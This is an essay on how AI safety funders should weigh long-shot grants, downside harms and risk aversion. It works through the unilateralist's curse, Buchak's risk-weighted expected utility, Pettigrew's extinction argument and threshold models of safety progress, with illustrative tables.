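Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, most of which never become very valuable. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* reports figures from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. In the funds that returned more than five times their investors' money, about 20% of the deals produced some 90% of the returns. These funds lost money on a larger share of their deals than funds with moderately good returns. They did better because they had more big wins, and those wins returned about 70 times the original investment, compared with 20 times for an average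 fund.

Coefficient uses the same analogy, and some of its work now looks much like venture investing. Manifund reports that Coefficient's call for founders of new AI safety organisations offers $200,000 to $2 million at a "pre-seed" stage, up to $20 million at a "seed" stage, and grants of $20 million to more than $200 million at a third stage. Coefficient also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy grantees might affect.

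The analogy explains why a high failure rate is compatible with good results. It is less helpful for achieving those results, because an investor eventually learns what each company was worth, when it is bought or its shares start trading. A funder might never find out whether its grants helped to prevent a catastrophe or made no difference. Manifund's use of later grants as a kind of share price doesn't solve this, since a start-up can also raise a lot of money and then collapse.

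A more serious difference is that an investor who puts $1 million into a company can't lose more than $1 million, even if the company does terrible damage to other people. A philanthropist who wants to reduce the risk of a catastrophe has to count that damage. As a reader commented on the post, a prospector can't find a negative amount of gold, but a safety project can make a catastrophe more likely, for example by drawing attention to dangerous information or by intensifying the race between AI companies.

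### Bets that can do harm

Suppose each long shot in the earlier portfolio still has a 5% chance of doing 30 units of good, but now also has a 5% chance of doing harm. If the harm is 10 units, the expected value is 5% × 30 − 5% × 10, or 1 unit, which is no better than a reliable grant. If the harm is 30 units, the expected value is zero. Adding more grants doesn't help, because a thousand of these long shots would produce about fifty successes and fifty harmful outcomes.

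Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for expecting a few enormously good projects are also reasons for expecting a few enormously bad ones. One such reason is that a project's impact is the product of many factors, such as how many developers adopt a technique and how long they keep using it. Wide, lasting use multiplies the benefit of a technique that makes models safer, but it also multiplies the damage from one that hides dangerous behaviour.

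They conclude that one should judge a type of project by its worst members as well as its best. If 99 projects each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, the type is harmful overall. Any review that looks only at top hits would miss that harm.

A project can also do harm by taking the place of a better one. A legislature that has just passed a weak AI law might not return to the subject for years, so a successful campaign for the weak law could mean losing everything a stronger one would have achieved. A mediocre team that starts an obviously needed organisation to test for a particular danger might discourage a better team from doing so. In both cases, the people involved could consider their work a success and never notice the loss.

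It can be hard to tell whether even a very large effect was good. Readers discussing *Counterproductive Altruism* on the EA Forum suggested that the top two or three AI companies all owe their existence to concern about AI safety. If so, that concern helped speed up the technology that prompted it. Another reader replied that the people at these companies might otherwise be working at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. Whoever is right, the effect was enormous, and anyone who judged it by size alone would count it as a success even if it did more harm than good.

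### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project needs only one funder. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this matters even when everyone means well. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

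In their model, N people independently estimate the value of an action, and each takes it if the estimate is positive. If each person has probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose funders' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a project's true value is −1. A single funder will mistakenly think it is worth funding about 16% of the time. The table gives the chance that at least one funder backs it, and also the chance for a good project with a true value of +1:

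| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) gets funded | Good project (+1) gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 84% |
| Any of two funders | 29% | 97% |
| Any of four funders | 50% | 99.9% |
| Any of ten funders | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Four funders, using their average estimate | 2% | 98% |

The most optimistic funder decides whether a project gets funded. With more funders, the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further above the truth, even though none of the funders is reckless or biased.

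The right-hand column is the case for hits-based giving. Coefficient doesn't require consensus because consensus tends to filter out unusual ideas, and with several independent funders a good but strange project has a much better chance of finding a backer. If the worst result of a project is that it achieves nothing, this is worth a few wasted grants. But if the project could do real harm, the refusals of other funders are evidence that a careful funder should take into account. The last row suggests how valuable it can be to ask them. (It assumes that their errors are independent. Funders who read the same blogs and trust the same experts will gain less from averaging.)

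When funders can't compare estimates, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each require a higher estimate before acting. If projects' true values vary around zero as much as the errors in the estimates do, each of two funders should act only on estimates above 0.54, and each of four only on estimates above 1. Their general "principle of conformity" is that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the curse.

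*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues that history doesn't support this principle and that Bostrom and his colleagues concede as much. Many valuable things began when one person ignored everyone else's advice. This is consistent with the table, because the harm from the curse depends on how many of the available projects are bad. A funder therefore can't decide using the formula alone. It also needs a view about the particular kind of project, and more caution where damage would be large or hard to undo.

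### How funders screen for harm

Coefficient Giving considers the best and worst plausible results of a grant and looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. One worst case it describes is a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back its own cause. In the 2016 essay, the worst case also determined how much work to put into finding counterarguments before going ahead.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a harder problem because so many people can start a grant. According to Manifund, around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000 for fast grants outside the main rounds. This helps the fund find unusual projects, but it also makes it more likely that someone will overrate a bad one.

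Survival and Flourishing Corp, which facilitates the fund's grants, can object to a proposal, most often because it thinks the risk of harm outweighs the benefits. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains how it now gets outside advice on disputed cases. Nine organisations reviewed 30–35 proposed grants and gave a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstained. Four have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

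The panel's opinions aren't binding. The company first told the people recommending grants that the panel could approve or veto grants, and has since blamed this on internal confusion. Giving every member a veto would have created the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse. With errors like those in the table, at least one of nine organisations would wrongly object to a good project 79% of the time.

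An advisory panel avoids this, and its members know the field well. But they come from organisations the company has worked with or recommended for funding, and some may compete with the applicants they judge. The company usually tells the people recommending grants how many opinions were positive and negative. It keeps each organisation's answers confidential so that members can speak freely, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest.

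In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators in its first year. He also said the company had declined to facilitate some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. If AI-related events become more chaotic, the company expects to see more grants with pronounced downside risks, to decline them, and to consult the panel more often.

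## Risk aversion about the world and about one's own contribution

A funder that has screened out the harmful projects may still prefer reliable ones because it dislikes risk. This dislike can take two forms. Outcome risk aversion means giving extra weight to the worse ways the world as a whole might turn out. Difference-making risk aversion means giving extra weight to the possibility that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm.

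The two kinds of risk aversion can lead to opposite choices. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe Evie, a donor with $1,000. She believes reducing the risk of human extinction has the highest expected value, but the chance that her gift prevents extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. She could instead pay for health care in poor countries, which would very probably do a modest amount of good. Many people in her position choose health care and say they are averse to risk.

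That explanation works only if the risk they mean is the risk of making no difference. Bednets will probably help somebody, so Evie is unlikely to have given her money in vain. But bednets do nothing about the worst things that could happen to the world, and someone who worries mainly about those has, if anything, more reason to pay for preventing them. In general, outcome risk aversion "can go either way", as Greaves and colleagues put it. Similarly, a long shot in AI safety that fails harmlessly leaves the world no worse off than if the funder had kept the money.

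### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak has a formula that can represent either attitude. List the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility is then:

REU = r(P₁)(u₁ − u₀) + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

- uᵢ is the value of outcome i, and u₀ is zero by convention.
- uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁ is the improvement from one outcome to the next better one.
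- Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as outcome i, which is pᵢ + … + pₙ. P₁ is always 1.
- r is the risk function, which turns each of these probabilities into a weight. It has to satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises.

If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person has a convex function, such as r(p) = p², which shrinks small probabilities by a larger proportion than large ones. Buchak's example is a trip to the beach that is worth 2 if the weather is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%). The expected value is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. With r(p) = p², the value falls to 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

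Now take the two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. With r(p) = p²:

- Certain grant: r(1) × 500 = 500.
- Risky grant: r(0.1) × 5,000 = 0.01 × 5,000 = 50.

Using this function means valuing each gamble as if you took it twice and kept only the worse result. The risky grant would succeed both times in 1% of cases, so it is worth 1% of 5,000, or 50. To match the certain grant, its chance of success would have to rise from 10% to about 32%.

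With Buchak's function, someone can value every life equally and still dislike the gamble. Economists more often explain risk aversion by diminishing returns, since a second million dollars adds less to a person's life than the first. That explanation doesn't work well here, because the 501st death prevented is as important as the first.

But the calculation counts only the deaths the grant prevents, so it represents difference-making risk aversion. For outcome risk aversion, each utility would have to include everything else that happens in the world.

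The four invented AI safety grants show what difference-making risk aversion does when projects can also cause harm. The last column again uses r(p) = p², and counts a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit in itself:

| Invented grant | Expected value | Risk-weighted value of the difference made |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for testing models | 2.5 | −1.8 |
| Speculative theory of alignment | 7.8 | −0.2 |
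| Bill requiring incident reports | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Campaign for an international moratorium | 6.0 | −5.3 |

Only the bill is better than doing nothing. The theory drops from first place because its 2% chance of success now has a weight of only 0.0004. The tool is the most likely of the four to work, but it ranks below the theory because it also has a 10% chance of doing harm. So even a funder with this attitude can't just pick the option most likely to succeed.

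### A thousand funders

Suppose 1,000 funders each choose between saving one life for certain and an independent 1% chance of saving 150. The gamble saves 1.5 lives on average, but a funder who takes it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 0.015 lives to her, so she saves the one life.

If they all reason like this, they save 1,000 people. If they all gamble, the expected total is 1,500. On average, about ten of the gambles succeed, and there is about a 13% chance that six or fewer do, which would bring the total below 1,000. A single foundation with the same risk function that made all 1,000 choices together would gamble, because the risk-weighted value of the total is about 1,235, compared with 1,000 for the certain lives. So each funder's caution leads to a result that the funders would reject as a group, even if the group were just as averse to risk.

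This reasoning assumes that the gambles are independent, but AI safety projects are not. They concern the same catastrophe, so many depend on the same facts, such as how hard alignment is, how soon dangerous AI arrives and whether governments are willing to act. In the extreme case, where every gamble depends on a single fact, the funders have a 1% chance of saving 150,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The expected total is still 1,500, but its risk-weighted value falls to 15, so a risk-averse group would choose the option that saves lives for certain.

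The successes don't add up in the same way either. Ten funders who each save 150 different people save 1,500 in total. But a catastrophe can be prevented only once, so if either of two projects would have been enough on its own, doing both is no better than doing one.

A large portfolio of AI safety grants is therefore much less predictable than a large portfolio of grants unrelated to each other. This gives a group averse to bad outcomes a reason not to stake everything on one premise, but it doesn't give any one funder a reason to mind her own failures more than other people's.

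### What is wrong with wanting to make a difference

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better. One of their examples uses a fair coin. The numbers measure how good the world is after each choice:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

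Option A improves the world by 10 however the coin lands. Option B changes nothing on heads and improves the world by 20 + x on tails. If someone applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes, she values A at 10 and B at (20 + x)/4, so she prefers A when x is less than 20.

Suppose x is 19. Under A, the world has equal chances of ending up at 10 or 20. Under B, it has equal chances of ending up at 10 or 39. Nobody who cared only about the state of the world would choose A. B stochastically dominates A, because it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some.

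Another of their examples has two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can either save two people for certain while doing harm equivalent to x deaths, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving four people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gambles are perfectly anticorrelated, so if both donors gamble, exactly one succeeds and they save four people for certain, without the harm. But each donor is risk averse about their own contribution, so both choose the safer option if x is small enough. With r(p) = p², each would accept harm equivalent to almost one death.

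(Benevolent people can also get a bad collective result, for instance because they are wrong about what the others will do. Rio and Renzo could know everything about each other's plans and still make this choice. The paper's authors don't consider the argument completely watertight, since someone could deny that benevolence has to work well in groups.)

Difference-making risk aversion can count against an action that leaves the world's prospects unchanged. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, describes two equally likely situations, where a tornado will strike in the first if you do nothing and in the second if you act. The chance of a tornado is 50% either way. But acting makes the world better in the first situation and worse in the second, and someone who is especially averse to doing harm will count that against acting. Almost anything a funder does might have accidental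 effects like these.

Greaves and her colleagues suspect this attitude is so common because many donors want their own lives to be meaningful, and fear that a sacrifice that achieved nothing would have been pointless. They don't call this immoral, but if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, it is odd to look for it in preferences that make the world worse. I find this convincing as advice to a funder spending money meant for other people. It is a weaker objection to someone who openly wants a satisfying career as well as a better world.

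### Insurance and lottery tickets

Outcome risk aversion avoids these objections, but it doesn't favour the option that is certain to help. Buchak compares three kinds of giving. A steady increase programme is certain to make life slightly better. Existential insurance lowers the probability of something terrible, such as nuclear war. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies.

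In her simplified world, the terrible outcome is worth −100, the ordinary one 0 and the wonderful one 100. Suppose the terrible and wonderful outcomes each have a probability of 10%. A donor can lower the first by one percentage point, raise the second by one percentage point, or spread the same expected benefit over the ordinary outcome:

| Type of giving | Gain in expected value | Gain with r(p) = p² |
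|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.81 |
| Steady increase | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.21 |

A risk-averse donor prefers insurance to the steady increase, and the steady increase to the lottery ticket. A donor who likes risk has the reverse order. In neither case does the certain benefit come first, so if the expected values are equal, an attitude to risk alone can't justify choosing it. (Aversion to unknown odds sometimes can.)

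Work to prevent an AI catastrophe is insurance in this sense, even if an individual project is very unlikely to succeed. It competes for resources with lottery tickets as well as with bednets. If two grants had equal expected value, someone averse to outcome risk would favour one that makes an AI takeover less likely over one that makes extraordinary abundance more likely.

Buchak also finds that a risk-averse donor has reason to divide money between charities whose successes aren't perfectly correlated, even if one is slightly better on average. But she makes exceptions for cases where one charity insures against a danger that already exists, where other donors already give heavily to one side, or where the world is so uncertain anyway that even a risk-averse donor should choose the higher expected value. The last two follow from looking at the whole world instead of one's own contribution.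 If everyone else funds technical work that assumes alignment is hard, a donor who wants to hedge against that assumption should give all her money to something else, because splitting it evenly would hedge only her own contribution.

She leaves open whose attitude to risk a donor should use. It could be the donor's own, that of the people the donor is trying to help, or one that morality requires of everyone. She expects many of these answers to lead to some degree of risk aversion.

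### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Insurance appeals to risk-averse people because it makes the worst outcome less likely. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that extinction might not be the worst outcome, because humanity could survive and have a very long and miserable future, for example under an oligarchy that enslaves almost everyone.

He compares a donation to prevent extinction with one to a group working for a peaceful end to humanity. The changes below are in units of one in ten billion, and the value of a future is roughly the number of extremely happy years of human life it is worth:

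| Future | Value | Probability now | Change from preventing extinction | Change from hastening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

Judged by expected value, preventing extinction is clearly good, because the happy future adds about 3 billion and the miserable one subtracts about 1 billion. With the risk function r(p) = p², the gain shrinks to about 6,000, because the happy future is so improbable, and the loss grows to about 2 billion. Pettigrew concludes that anyone whose risk function is pⁿ with n above 1.5 should prefer hastening extinction to doing nothing, and doing nothing to preventing it. He considers n = 1.5 mild risk aversion. A birdwatcher with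 that risk function would be about indifferent between seeing 35 new species for certain and a 50% chance of seeing 100.

The argument needs at least these premises:

1. The right choice is the one that the correct theory of rational choice recommends when it measures value impersonally.
2. Risk-weighted expected utility is that theory, and a moral decision may use a risk-averse function.
3. The worst long future is about as bad as the best one is good.
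4. Preventing extinction makes the miserable future more likely, and by enough to matter.

One of Pettigrew's reasons for the fourth premise is that an effort to secure a long and happy future may instead secure a long one that isn't happy. He also warns that researchers who imagine the most devastating uses of AI in order to prevent them might give bad actors a blueprint.

But his numbers make this effect very large. The donation to prevent extinction lowers the probability of extinction by less than one part in a million, while it raises the probability of the miserable future by a tenth. A more natural assumption is that the futures in which humanity survives gain probability in proportion to how likely they already are. Nearly all the added probability then goes to the mediocre future, and preventing extinction is better than doing nothing even with r(p) = p². With his values, this reverses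 only if the probability of the miserable future is more than about one in a million, a thousand times his figure. So the argument depends at least as much on the odds of a terrible future as on the attitude to risk.

Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse should reach the same conclusion. In one example, eight climbers share a rope, and their leader has to decide for everyone whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three would want to go down and five would want to continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should take them down, because someone who might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. So if most future people are risk-averse, decisions about their future should be too. A utilitarian could reply that she has no reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, because those attitudes are not part of the value of the outcome.

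Pettigrew also considers several replies. Art and science might make a good future better, with nothing equally bad in a miserable one. People in a comfortable future might evolve to be less risk-averse. Or the theory of choice might be wrong, because it can lead someone to refuse two gambles that together would guarantee a better result. Suppose that on each of two trips the birdwatcher can choose between a certain 49 new species and a gamble on 100, and exactly one of the gambles must pay off. If she plays safe twice, she sees 98 species, when gambling twice would guarantee 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both trips in advance, she will treat them as one choice and take the gambles.

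He presents his conclusion as plausible rather than proven, and many readers will find it absurd enough to reject one of the premises. A less extreme, practical lesson for AI safety is that a funder with outcome risk aversion should ask whether a project makes terrible futures more likely, as well as whether it makes extinction less likely. For example, a project that kept AI under the complete control of a small group might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of a terrible future.

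### A comparison with real charities

In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated how much these attitudes could change a donor's priorities. It distinguished three kinds of aversion: to the worst states of the world, to making no difference or doing harm, and to uncertain probabilities. It then compared several charitable programmes with two hypothetical projects for reducing existential risk, a "conservative" one and a "risky" one, which is the long shot. Both projects had one version whose benefits lasted 100 to 1,000 years and another whose benefits lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years.

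The analysis modelled outcome risk aversion with Buchak's formula. One model of difference-making risk aversion applied the same formula to the change a donation causes. Another, labelled "weighted by size" in the table, gave harm extra weight in proportion to its size. Both difference-making models counted an existential-risk project as beneficial only if it actually prevented a catastrophe.

The scores are orders of magnitude, so 3 means 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 and −3 means 1,000 units of harm. They are best compared within a column, because the units can differ between columns:

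| Programme | Expected value | Outcome risk aversion | Difference-making (Buchak's formula) | Difference-making (weighted by size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, long-lasting | 5.0 | 4.3 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Conservative project, long-lasting | 4.6 | 3.9 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Risky project, shorter | 3.2 | 2.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Conservative project, shorter | 2.8 | 1.9 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
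| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

With outcome risk aversion, the long-lasting projects stay at the top. With moderate difference-making risk aversion, all four projects become worse than doing nothing, because their small chances of causing a catastrophe now outweigh their chances of preventing one. A fairly small amount of aversion is enough for this. Someone who would save ten people for certain unless a gamble on saving 1,000 had at least a 3% chance of success should, on the model that uses Buchak's formula, refuse to fund any of them. (An expected-value maximiser would require 1%, and someone with r(p) = p² would require 10%.)

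The table includes corrections from November 2023, which lowered the conservative projects' scores in the last column from −2 and 0 to −3.8 and −1.6. Apart from rounding, the other scores in the table stayed the same. The corrections made the conservative projects look even worse to a donor who gives harm extra weight according to its size, but did not change the general pattern.

The results depended heavily on what counts as making a difference. In a further model, a donation made a difference if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. The conservative projects then remained very good even with a strong aversion to uncertain odds, while the risky ones became harmful. A funder that wants to be sure of contributing something could adopt this standard without giving up on AI safety, though it would still have to be confident that its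 projects lowered the probability of a catastrophe.

These results don't measure real AI safety work. The projects are imaginary, many of the inputs are guesses, and the models leave out indirect effects and diminishing returns as a field grows. The analysis is more useful for showing how much the results depend on the type of risk aversion than for ranking the causes.

### Pascal's mugging and the chance of making a difference

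In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. You are almost certain he is lying. But however small the chance that he isn't, he can name a benefit big enough that handing over your wallet has positive expected value. Most people think handing it over would be a mistake, and some critics think working on AI safety is a similar one.

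The objection is about the probability that you avert a catastrophe, which can be minute even when the catastrophe is likely. Defenders of AI safety sometimes reply that the probabilities involved aren't tiny because a catastrophe from AI is quite likely, but this doesn't answer the objection. Suppose astronomers agree that an asteroid has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in exchange for your wallet. Handing over your wallet almost certainly won't help. Greaves and colleagues make the same point about Evie, whose tiny probability is the chance that her gift prevents extinction, not the chance of extinction.

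The overall risk still limits how much anyone can reduce it, since nobody can lower a 1% risk by ten percentage points. But to decide whether AI safety resembles Pascal's mugging, we need to estimate how much difference one person or grant can make.

Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million, which is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row. That is small, but a billion billion times larger than Evie's chance. We can also explain in ordinary terms how the work could help, which we can't do for the stranger's magic. But the one percentage point is an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero or negative.

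Some people would ignore any chance as small as one in a million. If all 10,000 did so, none of them would do the work and they would lose the whole percentage point. Greaves and her colleagues therefore think that ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference leads to problems very similar to those of difference-making risk aversion. A person can reasonably refuse the mugger because his story is not credible, but it is harder to justify refusing to join a large effort just because one's own share of it is small.

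### The researcher's own risk

A researcher who takes on a long shot also risks her income, her reputation and years of her working life. She can reasonably be averse to these losses, because a year without pay would hurt her more than an extra year's pay would help. She can care about her own welfare without being mistaken about how to help others.

The same person might accept more risk with money she plans to give away than with money she plans to spend on herself. Her second $100,000 would add less to her own comfort than the first, but it might buy nearly as many bednets. Diminishing returns therefore give her less reason to be cautious with her donations. Carl Shulman's "Salary or startup? How do-gooders can gain more from risky careers" (2012) is an early essay on the subject.

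The danger for a funder is that good long shots go undone because the people who could attempt them can't afford to lose their income. Pooling the risk would help. Suppose a funder supports 50 researchers who each earn $120,000 a year, and each has an independent 20% chance that her project will close and leave her without work for a year. Promising each of them a year's pay if that happens costs the funder $24,000 per researcher on average, or $1.2 million for the group. The funder can expect about ten claims, and the chance of more than 15 is about 3%. Without that promise, a researcher might well demand a raise of much more than $24,000 to take the risk.

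If a researcher can get transition funding only when the funder closes her project, she has a reason to keep quiet about a fatal flaw and wait. She can stop sooner if the funder pays regardless of who decides to end the project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute provides a generous version of transition funding, giving scientists it drops two years of support. A funder can also publish careful negative results and recommend the people who produced them, so that a failed project does less damage to their careers.

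No payment can give her back the years or make her feel that she achieved something. But she may find failure easier to bear if she thinks of her project as one of 50 in a joint effort. Greaves and colleagues note that if the members of a group are risk-averse about what they achieve together, rather than about what each achieves alone, they avoid the trap that Rio and Renzo fell into.

This kind of insurance is least reliable when everyone needs it at once. The FTX Future Fund's grantees all lost their funding together, and a promise of severance from the same fund would have been worthless. A funder whose wealth is mostly in AI company shares could have a similar problem if the shares collapsed in value. Such a funder can protect researchers better by paying several years of a grant in advance, or by putting the severance money in a separate account that it can't use for anything else.

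## When the outcome is survival or catastrophe

In Buchak's comparison of insurance and lottery tickets, a donor's attitude to risk could change their choice because there were three possible outcomes. Many arguments about AI safety involve only two, in which humanity either survives the arrival of advanced AI or suffers a catastrophe. If only these outcomes matter and their probabilities are known, outcome risk aversion does not change how a funder should rank projects.

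Let p be the probability of survival if the funder backs a given project, u₁ the value of catastrophe, and u₂ the value of survival, which is higher. The two formulas then give:

- Expected utility: (1 − p)u₁ + pu₂ = u₁ + p(u₂ − u₁)
- Risk-weighted expected utility: r(1)u₁ + r(p)(u₂ − u₁) = u₁ + r(p)(u₂ − u₁)

Both rise with p, as long as the risk function r is strictly increasing, as r(p) = p² is. (If r were flat over some range, some projects would tie, but no pair would reverse order.) A cautious funder and a bold one should therefore both choose the project with the highest p.

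Risk aversion that comes from diminishing returns makes no difference either. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that expected utility theory lets people be as risk-averse as they like about the number of lives saved, if they use a curved utility function. But curvature only matters when there are at least three possible outcomes. When the only outcomes are survival and catastrophe, any utility function that gives survival the higher utility ranks the options the same way, by their probability of survival.

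The probability p already includes the project's own chance of failing. Suppose p is 50% without the grant. One project would certainly raise it to 51%. A long shot has a 5% chance of raising it to 70% and otherwise changes nothing. The long shot's effect has far more variance, but the overall probability is 95% × 50% + 5% × 70% = 51%, the same as with the first project.

Each of the four invented grants changes p by an amount equal to its expected value, so any funder who cares only about survival should rank the speculative theory first, however risk-averse she is.

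Risk aversion can still affect how much a funder spends on AI safety compared with other causes. Raising the probability of survival, p, from 2% to 3% adds as much expected value as raising it from 90% to 91%, but under the risk weighting r(p) = p², the second improvement counts about 36 times as much. A risk-averse funder who thinks survival is unlikely might therefore decide that her money would do more good elsewhere.

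### More than two outcomes

Humanity could also survive but lose much of the value of its future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises Maxipok, the rule that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The paper gives the example of choosing whether to form a strong world government. The government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

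If extinction is worth 0 and an undiminished future is worth 1, refusing to form the government has an expected value of 0.99 and forming it has a value of 0.95. Someone following maxipok would still form it. Attitude to risk now matters too. With r(p) = p², refusing is worth about 0.98 and is still better, but with r(p) = p⁶, refusing is worth about 0.94, so an extremely risk-averse person would form the government.

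The two-outcome result would be a good approximation if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or close to the best possible, and nothing we did could produce one in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any sufficiently good civilisation will eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might choose never to find out. This is a convincing reason to expect many possible levels of value, but it doesn't show that funders can tell which projects would lead to the better ones. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum post about the argument, thinks the maxipok rule may still be a useful heuristic even if its strong form is false.

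Some futures could also be worse than extinction, and Pettigrew concluded from this that a risk-averse person might prefer hastening extinction to preventing it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even strong risk aversion wouldn't justify this, because reducing the dangers that future people will face might be better. It also points out that our actions affect who those people will be and how they feel about risk. That makes it harder to appeal to their caution, as Pettigrew does, when deciding what to do now.

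The result also fails when a funder cares about her own contribution, but for a different reason. Even if the world has only two possible outcomes, a grant has three possible effects: it can prevent a catastrophe, change nothing, or cause a catastrophe. A funder with difference-making risk aversion may therefore reject a grant that raises the chance of survival, as she would with three of the four invented grants.

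### The threshold model

Even when everyone agrees to maximise p, variance can matter as a way of raising it. Suppose the world avoids catastrophe only if safety work has made enough progress by the time dangerously capable AI arrives. If progress follows a normal distribution, the probability of success is:

P(success) = Φ((μ − T)/σ)

- μ is the progress that safety work is expected to make by the deadline.
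- T is the level of progress required.
- σ is the standard deviation of progress.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 comes out below z.

The number in brackets is therefore how far ahead of the required level we expect to be, measured in standard deviations. It is negative if we expect to fall short. Greater variance moves the probability towards 50% from either side:

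| Expected progress | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units short of the required level | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Exactly at the required level | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units ahead of the required level | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

When catastrophe is likely by default, a wider spread of outcomes mainly adds cases of survival, because most of the unusually bad results would have been catastrophes anyway. If survival is already likely, the added spread mainly produces more catastrophes. The case for variance therefore depends on how likely survival is by default, not on a funder's attitude to risk.

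The pattern doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) gives the example of a team that takes ten shots, either all two-pointers, which it makes 60% of the time, or all three-pointers, which it makes 40% of the time. The team can expect 12 points either way, but the three-pointers have more than twice the variance. If it needs 18 points, its chance of reaching them is about 5% with two-pointers and 17% with three-pointers. If it needs only 8, the chances are 95% and 83%.

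A funder who doesn't know whether the world is ahead or behind has less reason to care about variance. Suppose she thinks expected progress is equally likely to be 2 units short or 2 units ahead. Her probability of success is 50% whether σ is 1 or 2, because raising σ helps in the first case exactly as much as it hurts in the second.

### Gambling when behind

An American football team that is 30 points down with eight minutes left needs four touchdowns. Short, safe passes might produce one or two, but the team would still lose. Long passes will probably fail too, but they are the only way to score quickly enough. Similarly, people who think the world is badly behind on AI safety should favour long shots over reliable, incremental work.

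Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, worked out when such gambles are worthwhile. One of his examples has three plays: a run that gains 3 yards 90% of the time, a short pass that gains 10 yards 25% of the time, and a "Hail Mary", a very long pass that gains 50 yards 2% of the time. The Hail Mary gains the least on average, 1 yard compared with 2.7 for the run. But if a team needs 50 yards in four plays, runs and short passes alone would fall short even if they all succeeded, while four Hail Marys give it about an 8% chance.

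Being behind isn't always enough to justify a gamble, because gambles usually lower the expected score. In Skinner's example, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-pointers but only 30% of its three-pointers, and faces a slightly better opponent. Switching to three-pointers lowers its expected score by 10% and raises the variance by 90%. The switch improves its chance of winning only if it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each remaining possession. With 20 possessions left, that is roughly 8 points, so a team trailing by 5 should keep taking two-pointers.

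The threshold model has a similar rule. A strategy that doubles σ is worth adopting if it lowers expected progress by less than the existing shortfall. For example, when expected progress is 2 units short of the threshold and σ = 1, the chance of success is 2.3%. A strategy that doubles σ raises that chance to 6.7% if it lowers expected progress by 1 unit. The chance stays at 2.3% if the reduction is 2 units and falls to 0.6% if the reduction is 3 units.

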